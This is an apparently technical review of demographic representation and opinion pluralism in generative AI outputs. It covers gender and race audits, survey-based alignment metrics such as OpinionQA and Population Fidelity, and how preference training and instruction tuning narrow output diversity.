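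Finkley and colleagues at the University of Washington studied characters whose gender the prompt does not specify. They asked six language models to continue a short story in which an animal says it must go somewhere. They used seven animals, four places and up to three temperatures, and ran each combination 50 times. Most of the models referred to many of the animals as "it" or repeated the animal's name.

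Some outputs state no group, so Zheng and colleagues recommend reporting both the fraction of outputs that do state one and each group's share of those outputs. The last column of the table applies this to the animal stories.

| Source | No gender stated | Male | Female | Female among gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
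| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Human writers | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Claude has the highest share of female characters across all stories. Among only the stories that state a gender, OLMo has by far the highest share, close to the human figure. GPT-5.1 stated gender more often than the older GPT-4o, and nearly all the additional gendered characters were male.

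The human figures come from 1,327 stories by readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site. Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to create a female character. But the readers wrote only about a trip to the river, while the models' average covers all four places. In river stories alone, 2.8% of the models' characters were female, compared with 13.4% of people's, a difference of a little under five times. The readers were also volunteers, not a sample of the public.

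Finkley and colleagues argue that avoiding gender can erase women, because the characters who do have a gender are overwhelmingly male. Neutral language excludes women across a large collection in which one character in 45 is female and 18 in 45 are male, even if a single story about an "it" excludes nobody.

The reason the models avoid gender is uncertain. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh, the senior author, describes deliberate neutrality by developers as a hypothesis. The results for OLMo 3 fit the related idea that developers have paid more attention to stories about people. Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training made women more common in its stories about human workers, but its gendered animals were still mostly male. Comparing OLMo 3's animal stories before and after post-training would test this idea more directly.

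### Where the audits agree and differ

Black people are scarce in the generated output in all three audits that measured race. Mucher and colleagues (November 2026) chose prompts that should have produced many pictures of Black people, including places with large Black populations and surnames that many Black people have. Imagen 4 Fast generated only 172 people labelled as Black in 15,000 pictures. The share of Black people in its pictures was below the census share for every prompt where the census share was above 5%.

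White people dominated the images generated from Balestrio's plain prompts, but van der Linden and colleagues found too few of them in the worker profiles. Differences between image and text models may contribute to this, but the profile template also asked for an ethnicity. Zheng and colleagues distinguish the groups a model mentions unprompted from those it gives on request, and an explicit question may lead a model to avoid the most common answer. Running the profile prompts without the ethnicity field would help test this.

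Women were overrepresented among the CEOs that Zheng and colleagues generated, but scarce in the animal stories and in many pictures of workers. Gupta and Brown found that women are 48% of American scientists, while four generations of Stable Diffusion showed men in 82–99% of their pictures of scientists. Gender balance can differ even between models from the same company. Google's image model produced almost only women, while its text model made most software developers women but most gendered animals male.

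Newer models have not clearly moved towards equal shares. GPT Image 2, the successor to the GPT model that Balestrio tested, still produced mostly men in the single-person pictures by Entezami and colleagues. However, their prompts concerned software engineering, and about 74% of American computer science graduates are men, so a male majority could be close to that share.

Van der Linden and colleagues see the similarities between four companies' models as evidence of shared causes, such as overlapping training data. The near-absence of Black workers in all four models' outputs supports this. But all four models received the same template, which the researchers acknowledge may have produced the similarities. Testing several templates on the same models would separate the two explanations better than adding a fifth company's model.

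## Measuring whose opinions a language model gives

Researchers can test a language model for distributional pluralism by comparing its survey answers with those of real people. Surveys work well for this because they have fixed questions, a short list of possible answers, and thousands of human replies that researchers can sort by age, religion or party.

### From survey answers to a distance

The researcher gives the model a question with lettered options and records the probability of each letter as the next token. Some probability goes to tokens that are not options, so the researcher drops those tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.25, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.025, which add up to 0.5, the model's distribution over the options is 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The reference distribution is the share of survey respondents who chose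 each option, in the whole population or in one group.

Survey options usually have an order, which total variation distance ignores. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and a model that always answers "not at all" both have a total variation distance of 1 from the public, though the first is clearly closer. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, therefore used the earth mover's distance, also called the 1-Wasserstein distance. It treats the two distributions as piles of earth and measures the least work that turns one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves. For K ordered options,

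distance = (sum from k = 1 to K − 1 of | P(k) − Q(k) |) / (K − 1)

P(k) is the share of people who chose one of the first k options, and Q(k) is the corresponding share for the model. Dividing by K − 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1.

| Option | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| A fair amount | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Not much | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Not at all | 5% | 5% | 35% |

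Both models in this example misplace 30 percentage points of probability, so both have a total variation distance of 0.3. Model A misplaces them by one step. Its cumulative shares differ from the public's by 0.3, 0 and 0, which gives an earth mover's distance of 0.3 / 3 = 0.1. Model B misplaces them by three steps, so its cumulative shares differ by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and its earth mover's distance is 0.9 / 3 = 0.3.

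### OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in 15 Pew Research polls. They compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it. Their alignment score is 1 minus the earth mover's distance between the two distributions of answers, averaged over the questions.

Those models are long out of date, but the results shaped later work. Each of the 60 groups was closer in opinion to the general public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. The models trained only on web text were closest to moderates and people with lower incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberal, well-off and well-educated people. All nine models poorly matched the opinions of people aged 65 and over, widowed people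 and Mormons. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group raised its score a little but did not close the gaps between groups.

An alignment score depends on which answer a model favours and how strongly it concentrates on that answer. On most questions, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave a single option more than 99% of the probability. It scored 0.72 for liberals and 0.66 for very conservative people, whereas the older, untuned davinci scored 0.77 for both. The newer model scored lower even for the liberals it supposedly favoured, because liberals disagree with one another and its answers did not reflect that range of opinion.

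A model whose answers are spread too evenly across the options can appear close to a group for no good reason, because it will appear to agree with whichever group is most evenly divided. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, from 2024, reports that the answers of 43 models depended heavily on the order and labels of the options, with a bias towards the letter "A". When the researchers randomized the order, the answers moved towards equal shares for every option.

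In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) ranked 66 countries and regions by how well their survey answers matched percentages that OLMo 3.1 32B had stated. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread nearly evenly over the options, and so were the model's percentages. Comparing the model's score for each group with the score from giving every option an equal share would expose such cases.

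Santurkar and colleagues got similar results when they reordered the answer options. They advise developers to use OpinionQA to look for problems rather than as a target to optimize, partly because a model that perfectly matched a population's views would also express its racist ones.

### Matching the total but not the groups

A model can match a population's overall opinion exactly and still be badly wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani describe a case in which two groups of equal size show 80% and 20% support, and the model reverses the two figures. Its total of 50% is correct, but its estimate for each group is off by 60 points.

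The total is the average of the groups, weighted by size, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Even a large error about a small group barely changes the total. If a model is wrong by 60 points about a group that makes up 4% of the population and right about everyone else, the total is off by only 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error of an ordinary poll.

Wu and Bodhwani present the reversal as a mathematical possibility. To measure how far real models misplace groups, researchers have to prompt the models for each group's answers separately and compare them with survey data.

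### Population Fidelity

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, did this with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes. They sorted respondents into up to 687 "cells" of people with similar characteristics, such as country, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They then used persona prompting to get each model's answers for the same cells, and scored the answers with three measures based on the earth mover's distance.

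- **Accuracy** is 1 minus the average distance between a cell's real answers and the model's answers for it.
- **Adaptability** shows whether the cells differ from one another by the right amount. The median distance between pairs of cells in the model's answers, divided by the same median in the survey, gives a ratio A. The score is A or 1/A, whichever is smaller, so half the real variation and twice the real variation both score 0.5.
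- **Structure** shows whether the right cells are alike. It is the rank correlation between the survey's distances for all pairs of cells and the model's distances for the same pairs. A negative correlation counts as 0.

The overall score is the geometric mean:

Population Fidelity Score = (accuracy × adaptability × structure)^(1/3)

A geometric mean is zero if any of its parts is zero, so a model that scores zero on one quality cannot make up for it by doing well on the others. Da Silva and colleagues illustrate this with three equal groups whose average answers are 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Each of the three models below matches the total exactly.

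| Model | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every group the same answers | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerates the differences | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Swaps the groups that average 5 and 6 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The overall score can stay high even when a model completely reverses the groups' opinions. Suppose that 20%, 50% and 80% of three groups support a policy, and a model gives 80%, 50% and 20%. The distances between the groups are unchanged, so adaptability and structure are perfect. Only accuracy falls, to 0.6, and the overall score is 0.84, slightly higher than for the model in the table that only exaggerates. A high overall score therefore means little unless accuracy is also high.

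Overall scores were mostly low across the study's 164 combinations of model version, question and way of collecting answers. The questions were about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. Median accuracy was 0.83, but median structure was 0.06, and structure was the lowest of the three measures in 159 of the combinations.

Even on accuracy, the models rarely beat a baseline that uses no information about groups. For this baseline, da Silva and colleagues gave every cell the average survey answer. Its accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question, and it equalled or beat the models in 157 of the 164 combinations.

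Small samples and mostly small models limit what the structure result can show. On the happiness question, cells averaged about 39 respondents, so chance affects the distances between cells, and even a perfect model would score below 1. Comparing one random half of each cell's respondents with the other half would show how far below 1. All the models were open-weight and could run on a single graphics card, except OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.6 Terra, which accounts for only four of the combinations.

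### Machine bias and cultural fine-tuning

Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* that a model's answers on any one topic varied little and leaned strongly in one direction, but that the direction changed from topic to topic without any pattern. They called this "machine bias". They disagree with people who worry about biased models and often assume that a model consistently favours some social group. Their result fits a finding from OpinionQA that even OpenAI's generally liberal models came closest to conservatives on religion.

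da Silva and colleagues first reproduced these results from the original model answers. For the open model Mixtral 8x7B, the median distance between cells on the happiness question was 0.033, compared with 0.115 among real people, so the model's answers varied less than a third as much between groups.

The reanalysis found a second fault. Answers varied too little between cells in 43 of the 52 combinations that used newer models without further training, and too much in the other nine. Only one of those nine had a structure correlation above 0.1. Making a model respond more strongly to a description of a person would therefore help little by itself, because the added differences would mostly fall between the wrong groups.

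They also tested cultural fine-tuning, which trains a model on a country's survey answers to bring its answers closer to that country's views. Following an existing method called CultureLLM, they trained one version of each of six models for Germany and another for Mexico, then compared each version with the original model on four questions left out of the training.

| | German version | Mexican version |
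|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the overall score rose | 21 of 48 | 19 of 48 |
| Comparisons in which it fell | 23 of 48 | 23 of 48 |
| Average change | −0.024 | −0.014 |
| Median adaptability within the country, before and after | 0.75 → 0.50 | 0.62 → 0.42 |

The Mexican training moved answers towards the Mexican average, improving that match by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the overall score within Mexico fell by 0.010. A developer who checked only the national average would have counted the training as a success.

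The fall in adaptability is unsurprising, because the training data paired each question with a target answer for the whole country and contained nothing about how Germans or Mexicans differ among themselves. A method that trained on the full spread of a country's answers preserved more of these differences, but da Silva and colleagues tried it on only one small model.

### Correlations between questions

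People's opinions on different questions are correlated, and checking a model's answers one question at a time doesn't show whether it reproduces those correlations. Suppose that half of a population supports each of two policies, and that everyone who supports one opposes the other. A program that draws each simulated person's two answers separately can match the level of support for each policy, yet about a quarter of its simulated people will support both, which nobody in the real population does. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review, warns that this can happen whenever a model generates each answer independently from the same description of a person.

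Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, calculated the average answers of ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives, to 175 questions from the World Values Survey. For every pair of questions, they checked whether groups with high averages on one also had high averages on the other. They then calculated the same group-level correlations from simulated answers and measured how well the two sets agreed.

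Researchers compared persona prompting with OpinionGPT as ways of making one small model, Phi-3 Mini, answer for a group. OpinionGPT is a set of versions of the model fine-tuned on posts from Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman.

| | OpinionGPT | Persona prompting | Two halves of the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on correlations between questions | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.999 |
| Agreement on correlations between topics | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.997 |

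On single questions, OpinionGPT improved the match more than persona prompting did for eight of the ten groups. Persona prompting did better on correlations, although both methods did badly. Williams and colleagues suggest that separately fine-tuned versions may diverge, while persona prompts all use the same model.

Survey noise cannot explain the low scores, because two halves of the real data agree almost perfectly. The gap between the two methods is less certain. Each correlation is calculated from only ten groups, and the published margins of error cover random variation in the model's answers but not the choice of groups. On another measure, the average size of the errors in the correlations, OpinionGPT did slightly better between questions. Phi-3 Mini is also weak by current standards, so the study is better evidence that the two kinds of test can disagree than that today's models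 would fail the second.

### Ways of obtaining a distribution

All these scores depend on how the researcher gets a distribution out of the model. There are three common methods:

- reading the token probabilities of the options, as in OpinionQA;
- asking the same question many times and counting the answers;
- asking the model to state what percentage of people would choose each option.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, showed how much this matters. They asked models to answer questions about politics, values and books as groups such as Republicans, women or the people of a given country would. They had the model write 30 answers in one reply instead of asking it each question repeatedly. The table gives the average total variation distance between GPT-4's answers and the real ones.

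| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.550 |
| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 |
| Stated percentages | 0.229 |
| Equal shares for every option, without a model | 0.363 |

GPT-4's token probabilities were less accurate than assuming equal shares for every answer, but the percentages it stated were much more accurate than equal shares. Part of the error in its sequence of 30 answers is unavoidable, because even 30 random draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

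Missing knowledge cannot explain the whole difference. In a simpler test, Meister and colleagues told models the exact bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were still far from the stated bias, although the percentages the models wrote down were close to it.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly has much the same weakness as reading its token probabilities. If the model answers immediately with a single letter at temperature 1, the share of runs that give each letter approaches that letter's token probability as the number of runs grows. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B named only two different places when asked 300 times for one destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis, but about 35 when asked once for a distribution. Researchers still need repeated questions when a company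 does not reveal token probabilities, or when a model reasons before it answers. Da Silva and colleagues had to use them for GPT-5.6 Terra.

Larger comparisons also favor stated percentages. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 million answers, generated with ten open-weight models and eight methods, with American and German surveys about politics. Stated percentages matched subgroups best overall. Token probabilities often did worse and were unstable. When the researchers reversed the options or replaced their text with letters, the larger models' most likely answers agreed only weakly across versions, at 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Having the model choose one option from a fixed list raised this to 0.74. Letting models reason first did not consistently help. *SimBench* (2025) also reports that stated percentages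 did better for every instruction-tuned model tested, though token probabilities worked reasonably well for models without that tuning.

Stated percentages, however, may not describe the answers a model gives. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues compared stated percentages with token probabilities for three open-weight models that answered World Values Survey questions as people from particular countries. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage did not have the highest token probability. If the program always picks the most likely token, users would never see that option.

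Models' stated percentages are also spread more evenly than real people's answers, while their token probabilities are spread less evenly. Liu and colleagues measured this across six models and three sets of survey questions, on a scale from 0 for a single answer to 1 for equal shares. Real people's answers averaged 0.75, stated percentages 0.85 and token probabilities 0.32.

They propose a mixture of the two distributions, weighted so that the model's most likely answer usually remains the most likely. This raised agreement on the top answer from 72% to 96%, but the average distance from real opinion grew from 0.29 to 0.34. With the mixture, Mongolia fell by 11 places on average in the country rankings. A high score for the mixture would be hard to interpret, because it describes neither the answers a user would see nor the model's best estimate of public opinion.

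The right method depends on the purpose. A company that wants to estimate how Republicans would answer a question should ask the model for percentages, since they are usually more accurate. Someone who wants to know which opinions a chatbot gives its users needs to sample its answers under the settings those users have, because a model could state that a country is split 60 to 40 and still give the majority's answer every time. Even sampled answers to multiple-choice questions are an imperfect guide, because users mostly ask open questions and get several paragraphs in reply.

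### How accurate the strongest models are

The newest evidence comes from stated percentages. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested 16 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, and expressed their accuracy as a number of survey respondents. A model is worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a poll of r randomly chosen people:

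r = V / G

G is the model's squared error, summed over the options and averaged over the questions. V is the sum of p × (1 − p) over the options, likewise averaged over the questions, where p is an option's true share. If a population is split 60 to 40, V is 0.48, and a poll of 23 people will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, while a poll of 49 will be off by about 7.

On 961 questions from older surveys, the models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents, and Claude Fable 5.2 did best. Giving every option an equal share was worth 4. On 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training, the best result was 49, probably because most of these polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models did better. For surveys such as Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, which cover populations with less presence online, the best model was worth only 13 to 17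 respondents. The worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

Bang and colleagues then looked at 20 American groups defined by traits such as age, party and vote in 2024. Using the whole population's answer for a group was worth 15 respondents from that group. Claude Fable 5.2's answers were worth 27, but the weakest of the 11 GPT and Claude models gave answers worth 6. For men and women, whose views are close to the national average, the national result was worth 179 respondents and the best model's answers 34, so the national result is usually a better guide to what women think than a model's answer.

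When the prompt included the real national result, the value of Claude Fable 5.2's estimates rose from 27 respondents to 163, and all 11 models beat the national result alone. A model that overestimates support for a policy in the whole population tends to overestimate it in each group as well, so the national figure corrects most of the error. The model still has to estimate how far the group differs from everyone else. Even without the new prompt, taking that difference from Claude Fable 5.2's original answers and adding it to the real national result gave estimates worth 116 respondents.

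Claude Fable 5.2 is therefore fairly good at estimating how American groups differ, which seems to conflict with the near-zero structure scores that da Silva and colleagues reported. This could be because Bang and colleagues used stronger models and broad groups, including political groups with very different views, while da Silva and colleagues used mostly small models and narrow cells from five countries. Running the Population Fidelity test on Claude Fable 5.2 would show how much of the gap between the two results comes from the model.

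Comparing models with each other is a poor way to check their accuracy, because they tend to err in the same direction. When the best model missed by more than 5 points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. On the older surveys, an optimally weighted combination of all 16 models was as informative as 25 respondents, compared with 23 for Claude Fable 5.2 alone.

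## How preference training narrows the range of outputs

Language models' token probabilities are usually more concentrated than people's survey answers, and preference training is one likely cause. When raters split 60 to 40 between two answers, training can produce a model that gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. For the same mathematical reason, raters' comparisons usually don't correct a group's skewed share of the outputs.

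### From raters' choices to output probabilities

RLHF adjusts a model to maximize

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The reward r(y) is the reward model's score for an output y. The probability of that output is p₀(y) in the starting model and p(y) in the trained model. The KL divergence is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the trained model's outputs, and β is the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

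At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one output to another brings no gain. This requires r(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) to be the same for every output, which gives

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO has the same optimum.

The rewards come from raters' comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that raters choose output A over output B with probability exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). If 60% of raters prefer A, then exp(r(A) − r(B)) is 60/40, or 1.5. For two answers, the formula becomes

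trained odds = starting odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

The table applies this to answers A and B, which 60% and 40% of raters prefer.

| Starting split, A/B | Penalty strength β | Trained odds of A | Trained split, A/B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 60/40 |
| 50/50 | 0.1 | 1 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 | 98/2 |
| 80/20 | 1 | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 86/14 |
| 80/20 | 0.1 | 4 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 231 | 99.6/0.4 |
| 20/80 | 1 | 0.25 × 1.5 ≈ 0.38 | 27/73 |
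| 20/80 | 0.1 | 0.25 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 14 | 94/6 |

A strong penalty preserves the starting model's skew, and a weak one exaggerates the majority's preference. In the table, the model matches the raters' 60/40 split only when it starts at 50/50 and the penalty strength is exactly 1. A model that starts at 20/80 would also reach 60/40 at a strength of about 0.23, but other prompts would need other values. No strength works for a model that starts at 80/20, because training can only raise the share of the answer that most raters prefer.

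Developers typically set the strength of the KL penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). At 0.1, if a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers and 80% of raters prefer one, training raises that answer's probability to 99.9999%. This is useful when the raters in the minority made mistakes. In the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that was probably random error. But it does harm when the disagreement reflects real differences in taste or opinion, especially if the raters in the minority belong to one social group.

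*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every output the starting model can give keeps some probability. This guarantee is weak because that probability can be tiny. If the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers and raters split 60/40 between them, training with a penalty strength of 0.01 moves the odds to about 400 million billion to one in favor of the majority's answer, so users would almost never see the minority's.

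These figures are for the best possible solution to the training problem. In practice, training usually stops before reaching it, and the reward model only approximates the raters' choices.

### Preference collapse and matching regularization

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues introduced the term "preference collapse" for the near disappearance of minority preferences. They showed that it can happen even if the reward model represents raters perfectly, because the starting model's skew carries over. Suppose the starting model gives an answer 99% of the time, but only 40% of raters prefer it. With a KL penalty strength of 1, the trained odds are 99/1.5 = 66, so the model still gives that answer 98.5% of the time, and the collapse is towards the answer that most raters rejected. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence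 does not solve the problem.

Xiao and colleagues measured how skewed real starting models are by generating two responses to each prompt with Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B and comparing the responses' probabilities. In most pairs, one response had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. This is weaker evidence about opinions than it seems, partly because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks quickly with length. The researchers suggest that differences in length may explain the extreme ratios. Also, each opinion has countless possible wordings, so two particular texts can have very different probabilities even if a model expresses their two opinions equally often.

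Xiao and colleagues propose a remedy called preference matching, which makes each output's probability proportional to exp(r(y)). Answers with 60% and 40% support would then appear 60% and 40% of the time, whatever the starting model. A developer achieves this by replacing the KL penalty with log p(y). They prove that no other penalty works, apart from variations that leave the optimum unchanged. Subtracting log p(y) adds, on average, the Shannon entropy of the outputs to the reward, so training favors variety as well as high scores.

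The plain version made OPT-1.3B produce unreadable text. The text's perplexity, which is lower for more natural text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Most possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and this version doesn't use the starting model to keep their probability low. The researchers therefore applied the matching penalty only to responses whose probability under the starting model exceeded a threshold, and kept a KL penalty for the rest.

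This conditional version brought the models' preferences closer to the reward model's. For Llama 2 7B, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 at a strength of 1, but only from 1.53 to 1.33 at 0.1, which is closer to normal practice. The best result for OPT-1.3B was a fall from 1.16 to 0.68. However, the entropy of the outputs was lower than after standard RLHF in every setting tested. The experiments used general comparisons of chatbot answers for training and did not measure group shares or survey opinions, so they provide little evidence that matching would make a model more representative.

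Slocum and colleagues keep the starting model but split the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights. One part, with weight α, favours entropy, and the other, with weight β, favours outputs that were likely in the starting model. For two answers,

trained odds = (starting odds)^(β/α) × (raters' odds)^(1/α)

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, an initial 80/20 split in outputs and a 60/40 split among raters give final odds of 4^0.1 × 1.5 ≈ 1.72, or a 63/37 split. The standard method gives 99.6/0.4 with the same β.

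They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which wrote 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. After standard DPO, the stories often repeated the doctor's name, the doctor's gender and the family relationship. The new method increased variety and garbled the text much less than raising the temperature to 1.4 did. Quality fell as α approached 1, the value for proportional representation, so they recommend a compromise between proportional representation and standard training.

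Researchers disagree about what causes the collapse. Both of these teams attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing average reward and treats the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the reward, the starting model and the penalty jointly determine the result. The formula fits this last account best. Without a penalty, the optimal model gives only the top-scoring answer, even if just 51% of raters prefer it. Adding a penalty restores some variety, but also the starting model's skew.

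### Why comparing single outputs does not correct group shares

A model can also have a skewed group share when raters have no preference between the groups. Li, Singh and Grover (2024), in *PopAlign*, generated 100 pictures of doctors with Stable Diffusion XL, and only six showed women. They argue that RLHF and DPO cannot effectively fix such a skew because raters compare individual pictures. The argument has four steps:

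1. A reward model scores one output at a time, and the score does not depend on what else the generator produces.
2. A group share is a property of many outputs, so no single picture of a doctor is unbalanced.
3. Raters who find a picture of a male doctor and a picture of a female doctor equally good will choose each about half the time, so the two pictures get the same reward.
4. Training multiplies the probabilities of outputs with equal rewards by the same factor, so their proportions do not change.

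If the starting model draws men 95% of the time, the trained model will too, however strong the penalty is. Hiring more raters would not help, because their choices would contain no information about the share of men.

The third step is the easiest to dispute, since raters may not be neutral. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that raters tend to favour typical text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct, and found that the answer with the higher probability under a pretrained model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They model this as an extra reward of w × log p₀(y), where w is the strength of the bias. Outputs of equal quality then have trained probabilities proportional to

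p₀(y)^(1 + w/β)

This makes an existing skew worse. With w = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 2, so starting odds of 19 to 1 become 361 to 1 and the share of male doctors rises from 95% to 99.7%. Zhang and colleagues estimated w at 0.57 and 0.65 with two pretrained models, but they used average probabilities per token, so these values can't be used directly in a calculation about whole outputs. They also studied text answers, and raters who like familiar phrasing do not necessarily prefer pictures of male doctors.

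Raters could also favour women on purpose to correct the skew, but they would have to do so by exactly the right amount. At a penalty strength of 0.1, if raters chose the female doctor 57.3% of the time, a split of 95% men and 5% women would become even. If they chose her 60% of the time, 75% of the doctors would be women. At a strength of 1, they would have to choose her 95% of the time to get an even split.

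### A reward that can reproduce any target

Scoring outputs one at a time does not in itself make a target share unreachable. Let t(y) be the probability that each output should have, and set the reward to

r(y) = β × log(t(y) / p₀(y))

In the formula for the trained model, exp(r(y)/β) is then t(y)/p₀(y). The starting probability cancels, leaving p(y) = t(y), so training reproduces any target that uses only outputs the starting model can produce. A closely related standard fact about DPO, which Li and colleagues restate, is that a trained model implies a reward of β × log(p(y)/p₀(y)) plus a constant.

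To change only the group shares, a developer can replace the two probabilities with the group's target and starting shares. For the doctors, with β = 0.1 and an even target, a picture of a woman gets 0.1 × log(0.50/0.05) ≈ 0.23 and a picture of a man gets 0.1 × log(0.50/0.95) ≈ −0.06. The mix of pictures within each gender stays the same. The developer can estimate the starting shares by sampling and labelling pictures, which is much easier than calculating the probability of an individual image.

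The exception shows that the main obstacle is the question raters are asked. A picture of a woman earns a higher reward because the starting model generates too few women, not because the picture is better. A rater choosing the better of two pictures knows neither the target share of women nor the current one. The developer must supply both, and they can differ from prompt to prompt.

There is some evidence that adjusting rewards this way works in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues rescaled rewards so that the optimum covers all high-scoring kinds of output, which increased diversity in language models and in models that generate chemical structures. They aimed to cover many good answers, not to reach a chosen share for each group. Li and colleagues instead changed the comparison, so that preferences are between whole sets of pictures.

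### Language models before and after tuning

Early evidence showed that tuning changes the form of pluralism as well as the amount of variety. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 controversial questions, taking five answers per question. The pretrained model usually answered yes or no, and its answers to the same question could conflict. The chat model mostly presented both sides, and its answers were more consistent. Tuning thus reduced distributional pluralism but increased Overton pluralism.

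Word overlap between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Length may explain part of this increase, because the chat model's answers were about eleven times as long. Lake and colleagues also found that the content missing from the chat model's answers was mostly unhelpful, so the loss of variety partly reflected better answers. This reasoning applies to questions where one answer can cover several views, but a story with a single doctor cannot balance men and women in the same way.

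The comparison does not show how much of the change came from preference training, because the chat model had also been instruction-tuned. Giving the pretrained model a few example answers in the prompt, without further training, raised the overlap to 0.23. Some of the change therefore comes from answering like an assistant.

More recent studies measure each stage separately. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. They generated 16 answers per prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version was instruction-tuned on reasoning examples from two other models, while the Instruct version was tuned further on broader data. For stories by the older OLMo 2, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) instead measured the branching factor, which is roughly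 the number of plausible next tokens at each step.

| Model | Change at instruction tuning | Change at DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −62% | −4% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | −38% | −23% |
| OLMo 2 7B | −42.3% | −20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | −14.9% | −25.6% |

Instruction tuning accounts for the larger loss of variety in three of the four models. A small loss at DPO may mean only that instruction tuning had left little variety to lose. Karouzos and colleagues give this explanation for the Think model, which lost 78% of its variety overall on a set of prompts that includes contested topics. They attribute that loss to the model's narrow instruction data. A final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers changed average variety by only about 5% in either version.

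*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) also shows that the effect of preference training depends on the data used for the earlier instruction tuning. After instruction tuning on summaries of Reddit posts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.46 for variety of meaning when it summarized news articles. DPO lowered this to 0.24, and PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, lowered it to 0.21. When the instruction tuning had used news articles, the score was 0.30 before preference training, and neither method lowered it.

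Instruction tuning does not always narrow a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs are more varied than the target data, and that fine-tuning can bring variety closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low. The choice of training examples is therefore an important part of the explanation.

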